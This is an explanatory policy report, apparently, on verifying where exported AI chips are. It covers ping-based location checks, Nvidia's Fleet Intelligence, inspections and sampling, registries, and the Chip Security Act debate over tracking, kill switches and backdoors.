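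Researchers are also looking for ways to identify a chip without relying only on its stored key. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying chips by the small physical differences that arise between them during manufacture. The landmarks would still have to time a chip's replies to limit where it could be.

### What would it cost?

IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Most of the hardware already exists, because the chips contain the necessary keys and the operator can rent landmark servers from cloud companies. The cost depends largely on how many landmarks the system needs and how well protected they have to be.

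Earlier research suggests that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide, according to AI Frontiers. A system that covered only the main smuggling routes could use far fewer. If each landmark cost $25,000 a year to rent, secure and maintain, 100 would cost $2.5 million a year and 500 would cost $12.5 million. With ordinary servers rented at $200 a month, 100 would cost $240,000 a year. The IAPS estimate is therefore plausible for a small network with basic servers, but probably too low for a secure worldwide one.

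Even $12.5 million is less than 3 percent of BIS's requested budget for fiscal year 2027, and about the price of 400 chips in the Super Micro case. That figure does not include the cost of the investigators who would have to follow up suspicious results.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it was developing software to monitor large groups of its chips. It presented the product, now called Fleet Intelligence, as a maintenance tool that customers could choose to install. The software could read information from the chips but not change their settings, and Nvidia said its chips had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors".

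According to TechInformed's summary, Reuters reported at the time that the software could also estimate a chip's location from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia planned to offer this first on its Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026 that Nvidia had since confirmed it was developing location verification that works this way.

Fleet Intelligence became generally available in May 2026, free of charge. A small program on each server sends Nvidia's cloud service a stream of data on power, temperature, memory bandwidth, network connections, faults and how heavily each chip is used. Nvidia publishes the program's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

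The service also performs attestation, daily or on request. The chip measures its firmware and configuration and signs the results with a key that Nvidia can verify. Nvidia's servers compare these measurements with the expected values and return a pass or a fail. A pass is strong evidence that the chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware.

Fleet Intelligence can perform attestation, a cryptographic check, only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but cannot attest them. This is a limitation of the service, since other software can already attest an H100. Nvidia might therefore be able to extend attestation to many of the chips already smuggled, but only if their current holders installed the software.

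It is less clear how Fleet Intelligence establishes a chip's location. Nvidia's *Usage*, the guide for people who install the program, describes an optional "compute zone" label that the operator enters and can change later. It also mentions a server address for obtaining a nonce (a number used only once), presumably as the challenge for attestation. Neither the guide nor Nvidia's May announcement describes landmark servers or estimating location from reply times.

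If a chip's location comes only from a label, a signature can show which chip sent the data, but an auditor still has to take the owner's word for where the chip is. Timing the chip's replies would let Nvidia check that claim against the speed of light, which limits how far away the chip can be. Fleet Intelligence already has the key, the signature and apparently the challenge. To turn these into a ping-based check, Nvidia would need to time the chip's replies at servers whose locations an auditor could trust.

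### The requirement for neoclouds

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which it described as a tool customers can use to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* had reported that cloud providers in the region had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

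When Nvidia announced the requirement, Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. The requirement should increase Fleet Intelligence's coverage considerably, but it would not apply to a shell company that claimed to be buying servers for its own use. Nvidia said it would also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

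Customers may accept the software if it helps them obtain chips. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues argued in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) that reliable location checks could reduce the need to extend export controls to countries that smugglers send chips through. BIS's November 2026 licence requirements for Malaysia and four other countries are such an extension.

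Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the American server supplier International Computer Concepts, which has a base in Malaysia, worries that the new rules will delay honest customers who have already passed background checks. But Rudometkin told the trade publication CRN that the company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if promising to install it helped customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS has not said that it will approve licences more readily for companies that use the software.

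## How far can location checks and inspections be trusted?

A fast reply to a ping is strong evidence that a chip is outside China, but a chip that never replies could be anywhere. In *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET concluded that a ping-based system would give BIS enforcement leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They also warned that the system's shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention.

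### How the methods compare

CSET judged each method on four criteria, which roughly require that an outsider can confirm the result (verifiability), the result is precise enough to reveal a violation (accuracy), the owner cannot falsify it (security), and BIS can repeat the check (repeatability).

Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Feldgoise about the comparison, which covered physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections (in which the owner sends a chip to an inspector), inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only pings and physical inspections met all four criteria. All the other methods fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

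How accurate a location check needs to be depends on where the chip is. An error of 100 km hardly matters for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km from Shenzhen, but in northern Vietnam it could put the chip on the wrong side of the Chinese border.

The researchers compared the costs of pings and physical inspections by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating how many diverted chips each method would detect. Inspections never detected more chips per dollar than pings. This is probably partly because an inspector has to travel to each site, while a landmark server can check thousands of chips from one place. The result seems to hold under different assumptions about costs and smuggling, but the simulations did not test either method against real smugglers. CSET's companion cost-benefit analysis recommends a ping-based system supplemented by a few physical inspections.

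The cost of a ping-based system depends largely on how many landmark servers it needs. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), Mark Dalton's critique of the proposal, cites a range of 39 to 500 from the CSET report. At $25,000 a year per server, the smallest network would cost about $1 million a year and the largest $12.5 million.

### What electronic checks miss

A chip can answer a ping only once it is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a ping-based system would not detect diversion during shipping or storage. This is a serious gap, because in the usual smuggling method servers go from a warehouse to China without ever entering the declared data centre. The system would show only that the expected chips had not come online. Data centres often open late, so for months a shell company could plausibly blame construction delays. The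 trackers that US authorities hide in some suspicious shipments fill part of this gap.

Chips that are switched off or disconnected cannot respond to a location check. Training a model requires fast links between the chips in a cluster, but not an internet connection. A Chinese laboratory could therefore make full use of smuggled chips without connecting them to a landmark server, and a military laboratory would have security reasons for staying offline. Some lawful owners, such as banks and government agencies, also isolate their most sensitive computers, so BIS would have to check those chips in person.

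Secure ping-based checks rely on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the chip that can prove the chip's identity and keep data safe from the rest of the machine. Some older chips covered by the export controls do not have one, according to R Street Institute. CSET considered adding the location check in ordinary software, in firmware or in hardware. It recommended firmware as a compromise, because software would be the cheapest but least secure option, while hardware would be the most secure but would work only in future chips.

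TechInformed reported that Nvidia was exploring ways to extend its location feature from Blackwell chips to older hardware. But buyers of smuggled chips have no reason to install an update, so any new system would miss most of the chips already smuggled into China.

A well-resourced state might also be able to falsify results. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that an adversary with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key. The paper proposes identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead, which worked with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Avellar and Grunewald add that an adversary could manipulate network delays or take control of landmark servers.

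A smuggler who wants to sell thousands of chips quickly would probably find it much easier to leave them offline than to fake their replies to location checks. The main reason to fake a reply would be to protect the company that bought the chips so it could keep buying. A state that needs a steady supply for its armed forces has more to gain from this than an ordinary trader, and more engineers to attempt it. A valid reply therefore does less to rule out diversion to a military buyer than to a commercial one.

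### What does silence prove?

If a chip does not answer, BIS learns only that no valid reply reached the landmark. The chip may be in China, but it may also be in a box, under repair or behind a misconfigured firewall. How suspicious BIS should be depends on how often legitimately held chips fail to answer.

Suppose BIS monitors a million chips, and smugglers have taken 20,000 of them to China, where none reply to location checks. In a given month, 5 percent of the other 980,000 also fail to reply, because of faults, maintenance or moves between sites. BIS would see 69,000 silent chips, and 29 percent of them would be in China. A chip's silence would therefore raise the probability of smuggling from 2 percent to 29 percent, which is enough to justify contacting the owner but far from enough to prove a violation.

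Longer silences are stronger evidence of smuggling. If only 0.5 percent of the honestly held chips stayed silent for six months, smuggled chips would make up 80 percent of those that had been silent that long. The pattern of silence matters too. A network fault could easily explain 500 silent chips in a data centre that has operated for years, but it would be a less convincing explanation if the chips belonged to a new company and had never replied since delivery.

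Even 80 percent is not proof, and BIS cannot tell which country a chip is in from its failure to reply, however long that lasts. BIS would still need an inspector, shipping records or an informant to establish what happened. It could act sooner if the export licence required regular replies. The owner would then have to explain why the chip had stopped replying, and suppliers could refuse further orders until the owner did so.

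The IAPS study *Location Verification for AI Chips* mentions that regulators could someday remotely disable or slow down chips in restricted locations. This more drastic measure would require technology on the chip beyond the location checks the study examines.

### Inspections, video and returned chips

Closing most of the remaining gaps requires someone to examine the chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald rated the main methods for effectiveness and for how much access they require. A high effectiveness rating means state-linked buyers, companies using intermediaries and professional smugglers would find the method difficult to evade. A medium rating means a sophisticated adversary could evade it.

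| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Expensive; owners may substitute replicas |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Staged or synthetic footage |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Staged or synthetic footage |
| Random request to return a chip | High | Relatively invasive | Altered serial numbers; needs a registry |
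| Ping-based check | High | Not invasive | Cannot check chips in transit or offline |

Avellar and Grunewald state that they based these ratings on their own judgement, not on empirical testing. Their high rating for return requests conflicts with CSET's finding that mail-in inspections are not secure enough. Readers of either study could still disagree about how capable smugglers are and how carefully officials examine what they receive.

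An on-site inspector compares the serial numbers in a data centre with those the company has reported. This can fail if the labels are false, as allegedly happened with replica servers in the Super Micro case. One of the defendants also allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend confirming the identity of everyone present, looking for signs of tampering and checking that the machines work. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and have it prove its identity cryptographically, which a replica cannot do. This takes longer than reading a label, so inspectors might test only a sample.

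Video inspections are cheaper than visits and have precedents in arms control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. But AI systems can now generate convincing video in real time, so live video alone no longer proves much. An auditor can make deception harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Fixed cameras that film one another can also reveal interference. Avellar and Grunewald still rate both auditor-directed video and fixed cameras below a visit.

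Return requests would let BIS check chips without sending an inspector. BIS would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Avellar and Grunewald credit the idea to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023). A chip could be flown in from another country within two days, so officials would also need reliable courier records to confirm where it was sent from.

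Removing chips for inspection would probably cause little disruption. A study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois found that technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of failures. Data centre staff already know how to swap chips, and BIS could lend a replacement while it examined the original. But embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a replica or an altered serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

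### How many chips should an inspector check?

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip to discover a large gap. If a share *p* of a large stock is missing and an inspector checks *n* chips chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 5 percent of the chips in a stock are missing, and an inspector checks on 60 chosen at random. Each check has a 95 percent chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance that all 60 are in place is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The size of the stock hardly matters, so 60 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 10,000.

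| Share of chips missing | Chance that 60 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 99.8 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 95 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 6 percent | 2,995 |

Sampling would have been very effective for Megaspeed, whose sites held the equivalent of about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips it had imported. Inspectors who asked to see ten chips chosen at random from the import records would have had about a 99 percent chance of picking at least one that was not there. They would still have had to find out whether the missing chip was in storage, lawfully sold or in China.

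Small diversions are much harder to find. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, which would be about 0.2 percent of a stock of a million. If that many were diverted, 60 checks would have a 12 percent chance of finding at least one missing, and inspectors would need about 1,460 checks to raise the chance to 95 percent. If a military laboratory obtained 16 chips from the same stock, the chance of finding one missing with 60 checks would be about 0.1 percent.

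An inspection can also find nothing wrong when many chips are missing. If all 60 sampled chips are present, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that less than 5 percent of the stock is missing. In a stock of a million, nearly 50,000 chips could still be missing, about 24 times as many as DeepSeek used.

The formula holds only if inspectors have a complete list of chips, choose from it at random, and get the right answer from every check. A company could leave out the chips it has sold if it supplies the list, or avoid showing the gaps if it chooses which racks inspectors see. If inspectors mistook replicas for real chips half the time, the chance of detecting that 5 percent of chips are missing with 60 checks would fall from 95 to 78 percent.

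The distribution of the missing chips also matters. Suppose BIS monitors 20 companies with equal numbers of chips, and one has sent its entire stock to China while the other 19 are honest. Overall, 5 percent of the chips are missing, but an inspector who checks 60 chips at one randomly chosen company has only a 1 in 20 chance of finding the violation. Drawing the 60 from a combined list of all the companies' chips would raise the chance to 95 percent, but the inspector might have to visit nearly every company. Return requests can cover many sites without that travel, and pings can check every connected chip instead of a sample.

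Announced visits undermine another assumption, that a chip missing when BIS selects it will still be missing when the inspector arrives. With enough warning, an owner can borrow chips from another site or put replicas in the empty racks. If the owner can fill every gap, checking 6,000 chips will reveal no more than checking 60. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill for mentioning "periodic" audits without requiring the random or short-notice visits that nuclear inspectors use. Rehman has no legal training, but this point does not depend on a legal interpretation. An announced visit can still be useful if the gap is very large, since finding thousands of working substitutes would be expensive. It is much less useful if inspectors accept a label as proof that a machine is genuine.

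### The missing registry

All of these methods work better if BIS knows which chips should be where, but the US government has no complete record of this. Export filings show past shipments, not current stock, and most companies do not have to keep inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald note an exception for foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance under a special programme, which must keep logs and report twice a year.

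At the Senate hearing on December 3, senators repeatedly asked Jensen Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed. McGuire (2026) calls his answers "evasive and noncommittal" in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to each data centre. Nvidia's sales records would not be enough, because Megaspeed reportedly received chips from other companies too.

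A central registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and expected location, with updates after every sale or move. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notification of exports, reexports and changes of ownership. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) proposes tracking each chip from the factory until its destruction, and compares this with the accounting system for nuclear material. Chips are easier to count than uranium because each one can be identified individually. But most countries have agreed by treaty to let international inspectors check their nuclear records, while a US chip registry would depend on foreign resellers reporting to an American agency. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS could get enough cooperation to cover reexports everywhere.

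A registry would not stop a company from filing a false entry, but it would be useful because each entry is a specific claim that others can test. If two companies report the same serial number, or a chip responds to a location check from a country where no registered owner operates, BIS knows which records to examine.

Chips often change hands, so CSET recommends making one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, checking its location and reporting any discrepancy. Otherwise a distributor could blame a reseller for failing to update the records, and the reseller could blame its customer. The responsible organisation could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

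CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers and the servers that collect the reports. Nvidia already has much of the necessary software, but reporting a large customer could cost it billions of dollars in sales. An independent operator would have less to lose by reporting a violation, but it would hold sensitive information about the world's data centres and attract hackers, so certification would need to cover its security as well as its independence.

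### Useful leads or false assurance?

Feldgoise told Tavenner that no enforcement system could stop smuggling completely, and that the aim is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. By that standard, a check can be worthwhile even if smugglers can evade it. The Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case bought about $2.5 billion of servers over two years. If BIS had noticed within a few months that most of them had never come online, it could have investigated and suppliers could have refused later orders. AI Frontiers similarly argued that location checks would help regulators direct their limited resources towards suspicious activity.

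Smugglers would adapt, but their costs would rise. They might have to replace front companies more often, equip a convincing data centre or keep some genuine chips to show inspectors. At the prices described earlier, a smuggled chip sells for roughly $15,000 to $31,000 more than it cost. A check that added a few hundred dollars to the cost of each chip would deter few smugglers, while one that exposed a front company after its first order could remove most of the profit. Feldgoise considers the total deterrent effect "unknowable".

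Critics argue that the checks could do more harm than good. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* claims that real-time tracking is "simply not feasible at scale". Nvidia already monitors more than 100,000 chips for customers who have installed its software, which weakens that claim where owners cooperate. The article's more persuasive point is that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it.

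R Street Institute is more concerned about cybersecurity. It argues that a new communication path to a chip's trusted execution environment could expose customers' data, and that attackers could target or overload the landmark servers. Attestation already sends signed messages from chips to outside servers, so the path is not entirely new, and Dalton does not demonstrate an attack. But a firmware flaw could affect every chip that used the system, including chips owned by customers who had followed the rules.

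False assurance from location checks is most dangerous if the government relaxes other controls because chips pass them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS must now choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling, and that location verification "resolves this dilemma" by letting American companies export more. If BIS approved more sales on this basis, each failure of the checks could let more chips reach users the export controls are meant to exclude.

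The IAEA made a comparable mistake in Iraq. According to Avellar and Grunewald, it relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began combining inspections with a much wider range of information about each country. BIS could similarly compare location checks with trade data, electricity use and reports from informants, and keep requiring licences in places where smuggling is common.

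Neither side has much evidence from actual use. CSET recommends that BIS first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria, then decide after a testing period whether to require particular methods. The testing period could show how often chips that have not been diverted stop responding, and how many leads BIS has the staff to pursue. BIS would also have to test how often a check misses a diverted chip, for example by sending inspectors to data centres where every chip had passed.

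## What would the Chip Security Act require, and who opposes it?

The Chip Security Act would order the Commerce Department to require a way to detect the diversion of exported data-centre AI chips. Commerce would choose the method, and could accept an inspection or a company's signed statement instead of an electronic check. Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to put the Act in the annual defence bill, but the Senate had not passed it as of December 7.

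### How the text has changed

Republicans and Democrats introduced the bill in May 2025. It would have required chipmakers to add location verification to their hardware, a prospect that worried the industry, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July 15, proposes extending the first deadline from 180 days to one year and adding a list of methods that need no change to the chip, such as audits.

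Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican and the bill's main sponsor in the House, then prepared a version for that year's defence bill. The August 2025 draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), kept most of the July wording but was unfinished. A drafter had written "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" beside a clause letting Commerce demand information for its records. The Act did not become law that year.

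The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a new version of the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed a longer version for the next defence bill.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| What a check must show | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
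| Accepted methods | Any that verify location; no list | Audits, company certifications, pings and others | Much the same list |
| Chips | 3A090, 4A090 and related classes | The same, but Commerce may limit them to AI data-centre products | Data-centre products only; no ordinary processors or network switches |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | Commerce may require reports when a check fails |
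| Later requirements | Study within one year; Commerce must impose any methods it finds appropriate | Study within two years; same duty | Study within two years; Commerce may impose them |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Study of ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | No instruction to require them | No instruction to require them |

The March 2026 version already had the one-year deadline and required checking only whether a chip had gone illegally to a destination of concern. Rehman quotes it as requiring this "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment replaced that phrase with a weaker condition, that the requirement be consistent with recommendations Commerce itself will write.

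A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other that Commerce names. This narrower test suits ping-based checks, since a fast reply can rule out China but cannot give an address. However, it drops part of what the 2025 texts covered. If a Malaysian company sold its servers to a front company across the street, the 2025 texts would have required a licence holder who learned of the sale to tell BIS that the chips had a new user. Under the June amendment, the servers could still pass a check as long as they stayed out of destinations of concern.

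### What exporters would have to do

If the June text became law on January 1, 2027, Commerce would have to meet these deadlines:

- By July 30, 2027, it would report to Congress on the methods it planned to require and what they would cost.
- By September 28, it would publish draft rules for comment.
- By January 1, 2028, it would issue the final rule and begin requiring the methods.
- By January 1, 2029, it would assess whether to strengthen them, and it could impose any improvements up to two years after finishing that assessment.

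These dates are all deadlines, so Commerce could move faster, but exporters might still ship chips in 2027 without any check. The requirement applies when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so a chip already installed in Johor would not need a check until it moved or changed hands.

The amendment names three methods Commerce can use and allows others that work with "significant confidence". The first is a periodic audit or inventory at the approved site. The second is a periodic statement that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable. The bill calls this an attestation, but it doesn't involve a chip's cryptographic proof of identity. Commerce must also find that the American company keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The third is a ping-based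 check through a trusted landmark server.

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it might accept a yearly statement from an American cloud company in Germany but require pings and surprise visits from a new company in Malaysia. Megaspeed is Singaporean, so it could not have vouched for its own chips unless Commerce had judged it reliable.

The amendment would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep the registry that enforcement officers lack, with the location and current end user of each chip. The July 2025 draft allowed Commerce to demand information for the registry only from holders of a licence or other authorisation. The June amendment extends this power to anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or physical security. A distributor or warehouse operator could therefore have to supply records even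 if it had never applied for a licence.

The requirement to add security mechanisms would not apply to companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, or to chips inside the United States. Commerce could waive the requirements altogether, but only if it found that the checks put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they are inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers have not dealt with competition from foreign chips. It would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice, up from seven days in the 2025 drafts.

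### Does any version mention military use?

The May and July 2025 texts do not mention military use. The closest provision was in the original bill, which directed Commerce to study "workload verification methods" for checking what kind of computation a chip performs. Such a method might distinguish training from inference, but would not necessarily show whether the resulting model was for civilian or military use. The July draft removed the study. Later versions still let Commerce examine any other method of preventing unauthorised use, which could include workload verification.

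The June 2026 amendment is the first of these texts to deal with military use explicitly. It would require the Defense Department to report every year on how the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, uses AI and exploits its access to American and allied chips. The first report would be due 180 days after the Act became law, a month before Commerce's report on tracking methods.

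The two reports have no formal connection. The amendment does not require the Defense Department to use location data or Commerce to check whether a chip serves the Rocket Force. Intelligence agencies would probably have to supply most of the evidence. The report would also leave out the rest of the PLA, including the Cyberspace Force, where one unit sought Nvidia servers to crack passwords.

Politicians nevertheless promote chip controls largely on military grounds. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, told its December 3 hearing that no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Act could make it harder for the PLA to get smuggled chips, but apart from the Defense Department's report, it would treat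 those chips the same whether they were in a Shenzhen games company or a missile laboratory.

### Where the bill stands

Leading senators agreed in July to include the Chip Security Act in a package of amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Sponsors favour the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The technology industry strongly opposed all three bills and the administration had not publicly taken a position, according to a news item reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). Senate Democrats blocked debate on the defence bill that week because of the war with Iran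 and the bill's cost.

The three measures gained support in the autumn after reports that Jensen Huang had an affair with Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence. Jensen Huang says he did not believe she was a spy and never gave her confidential information. Reuters reported on November 10 that the allegations had made new legislation more likely (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

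Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026, citing Politico). According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed, and they expected to release the combined text within days. The final wording may differ from Huizenga's June amendment because the two chambers have negotiated since.

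The White House had not publicly endorsed the Act when Scott did. During the hearing, President Trump posted that the government's investigation of Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to continue if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The post does not show whether Trump would sign a defence bill containing the chip measures.

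In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove the GAIN AI Act, another proposal to restrict chip sales, from a defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million on that campaign. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* described a larger effort, led by Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, to win permission for sales to China.

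Banks said on December 5 that the Senate was "about to" pass the measures, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The article also cites a Ronald Reagan Institute survey in which 57 percent of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36 percent opposed them. That suggests the public would accept a sales ban, but the question was not about tracking.

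Under the Act, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would choose the methods and decide whether to create a registry. He is due to testify before the Banking Committee on December 17.

### Is it technically feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

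Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. Foster also has an interest in presenting the bill as practical. But Nvidia's later conduct makes his account more credible. Two months after the SIA's statement, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available. In his opening statement to the Senate on December 3, Huang presented it as a tool to "detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He wrote that no company could stop smuggling alone, but took no position on the Chip Security Act.

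The SIA's objection is also weaker against the current text than against the original bill. The June amendment covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day it becomes law, and it does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware. If pings did not work for an older chip, Commerce could use an audit. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, similarly argues that it does not mandate a specific technology and that audits could cover data centres without an internet connection.

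The objection that location verification is untested is harder to dismiss. Engineers have built prototypes, but nobody has published results from a mandatory system covering reluctant chip owners in many countries. The bill would give the Commerce Department seven months to assess the methods before reporting to Congress, but it does not require the kind of field trial that CSET recommends.

Some supporters of location checks would profit from a requirement. Lucid Computing, a start-up, sells software that verifies where AI chips are. Its engineers know the technology well, but the company has as much reason to stress that tracking is easy as the SIA's members have to stress that it is hard. A public trial would be better evidence than a statement from either.

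### The dispute over backdoors

People arguing about security often confuse four things. A location check makes a chip prove its identity and reveal roughly how far away it is. A kill switch lets someone disable the chip remotely. Geofencing makes the chip stop or slow down by itself outside a permitted area. A backdoor is a hidden way into the chip that its maker or a government could use to read data or take control.

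On July 31, 2025, soon after the bill appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. The agency published no evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied there was one, and a few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, publicly argued against building backdoors or kill switches into chips.

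Reber's comparison was with the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s that let the government obtain users' keys. Researchers found flaws in it, and the government abandoned the plan. The comparison fits a kill switch fairly well, because anyone who stole the means of controlling it might be able to disable chips around the world. It fits a ping less well, because a landmark server doesn't need the customer's data or the ability to change what the chip does.

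But the fear of a kill switch had some basis. The May 2025 bill would have required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them. The House draft removed that study two weeks before the Chinese agency summoned Nvidia, and it stated that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require a kill switch or geofencing.

This clause makes clear that the Act does not order Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not forbid Commerce from requiring one. The June 2026 amendment separately preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, so a future Secretary could try to use those to require one. The July 2025 text said it did not direct Commerce to require mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The amendment changed this to "meaningfully undermine", which leaves room for a mechanism that adds a small risk.

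A chip owner could still reasonably worry that a location check creates security risks. The firmware that answers the landmark adds some code that attackers can probe, and an attacker who compromised Nvidia's updates could do far more damage than one who only learned where a chip was. The June amendment would require Commerce to analyse possible new vulnerabilities, but only in its later study of stronger methods, due a year after the first methods took effect. It would make more sense to do this analysis before the first requirement.

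### Lost sales and Chinese suspicion

Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued in November that lawmakers should leave new chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the AI chip industry (Tiahrt 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). He is one of several critics who fear that the measures would weaken American companies. Foreign customers might delay orders while they worked out the new rules, or object to an American agency knowing where their computers are.

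The direct cost of a ping-based system would probably be too small to put customers off. Even the largest landmark network would cost $12.5 million a year, or $12.50 per chip if it monitored a million chips. Inspections would cost more and would also take up customers' staff time.

Buyers who refused American chips would also have few alternatives in the near term, because Huawei makes relatively few chips and Chinese customers want most of them. Over several years, however, a government that distrusted American tracking might spend more on developing its own supply.

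Supporters hope that reliable checks would lead the United States to relax other restrictions. The June amendment would require Commerce to tell Congress whether it recommends more flexible controls for chips with security mechanisms. Commerce would only have to report its recommendation, so a Malaysian company that accepted tracking would have no guarantee of easier licensing.

China's objections are broader. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had denounced the plan to attach all three bills to the defence bill, calling it a threat to global supply chains. Tom's Hardware noted in March, in *US senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*, that China had been wary even when it only suspected Nvidia's chips of containing tracking. After the summons over the H20, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying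 the chip, though they also had another reason to do so, since fewer Nvidia sales would help Huawei.

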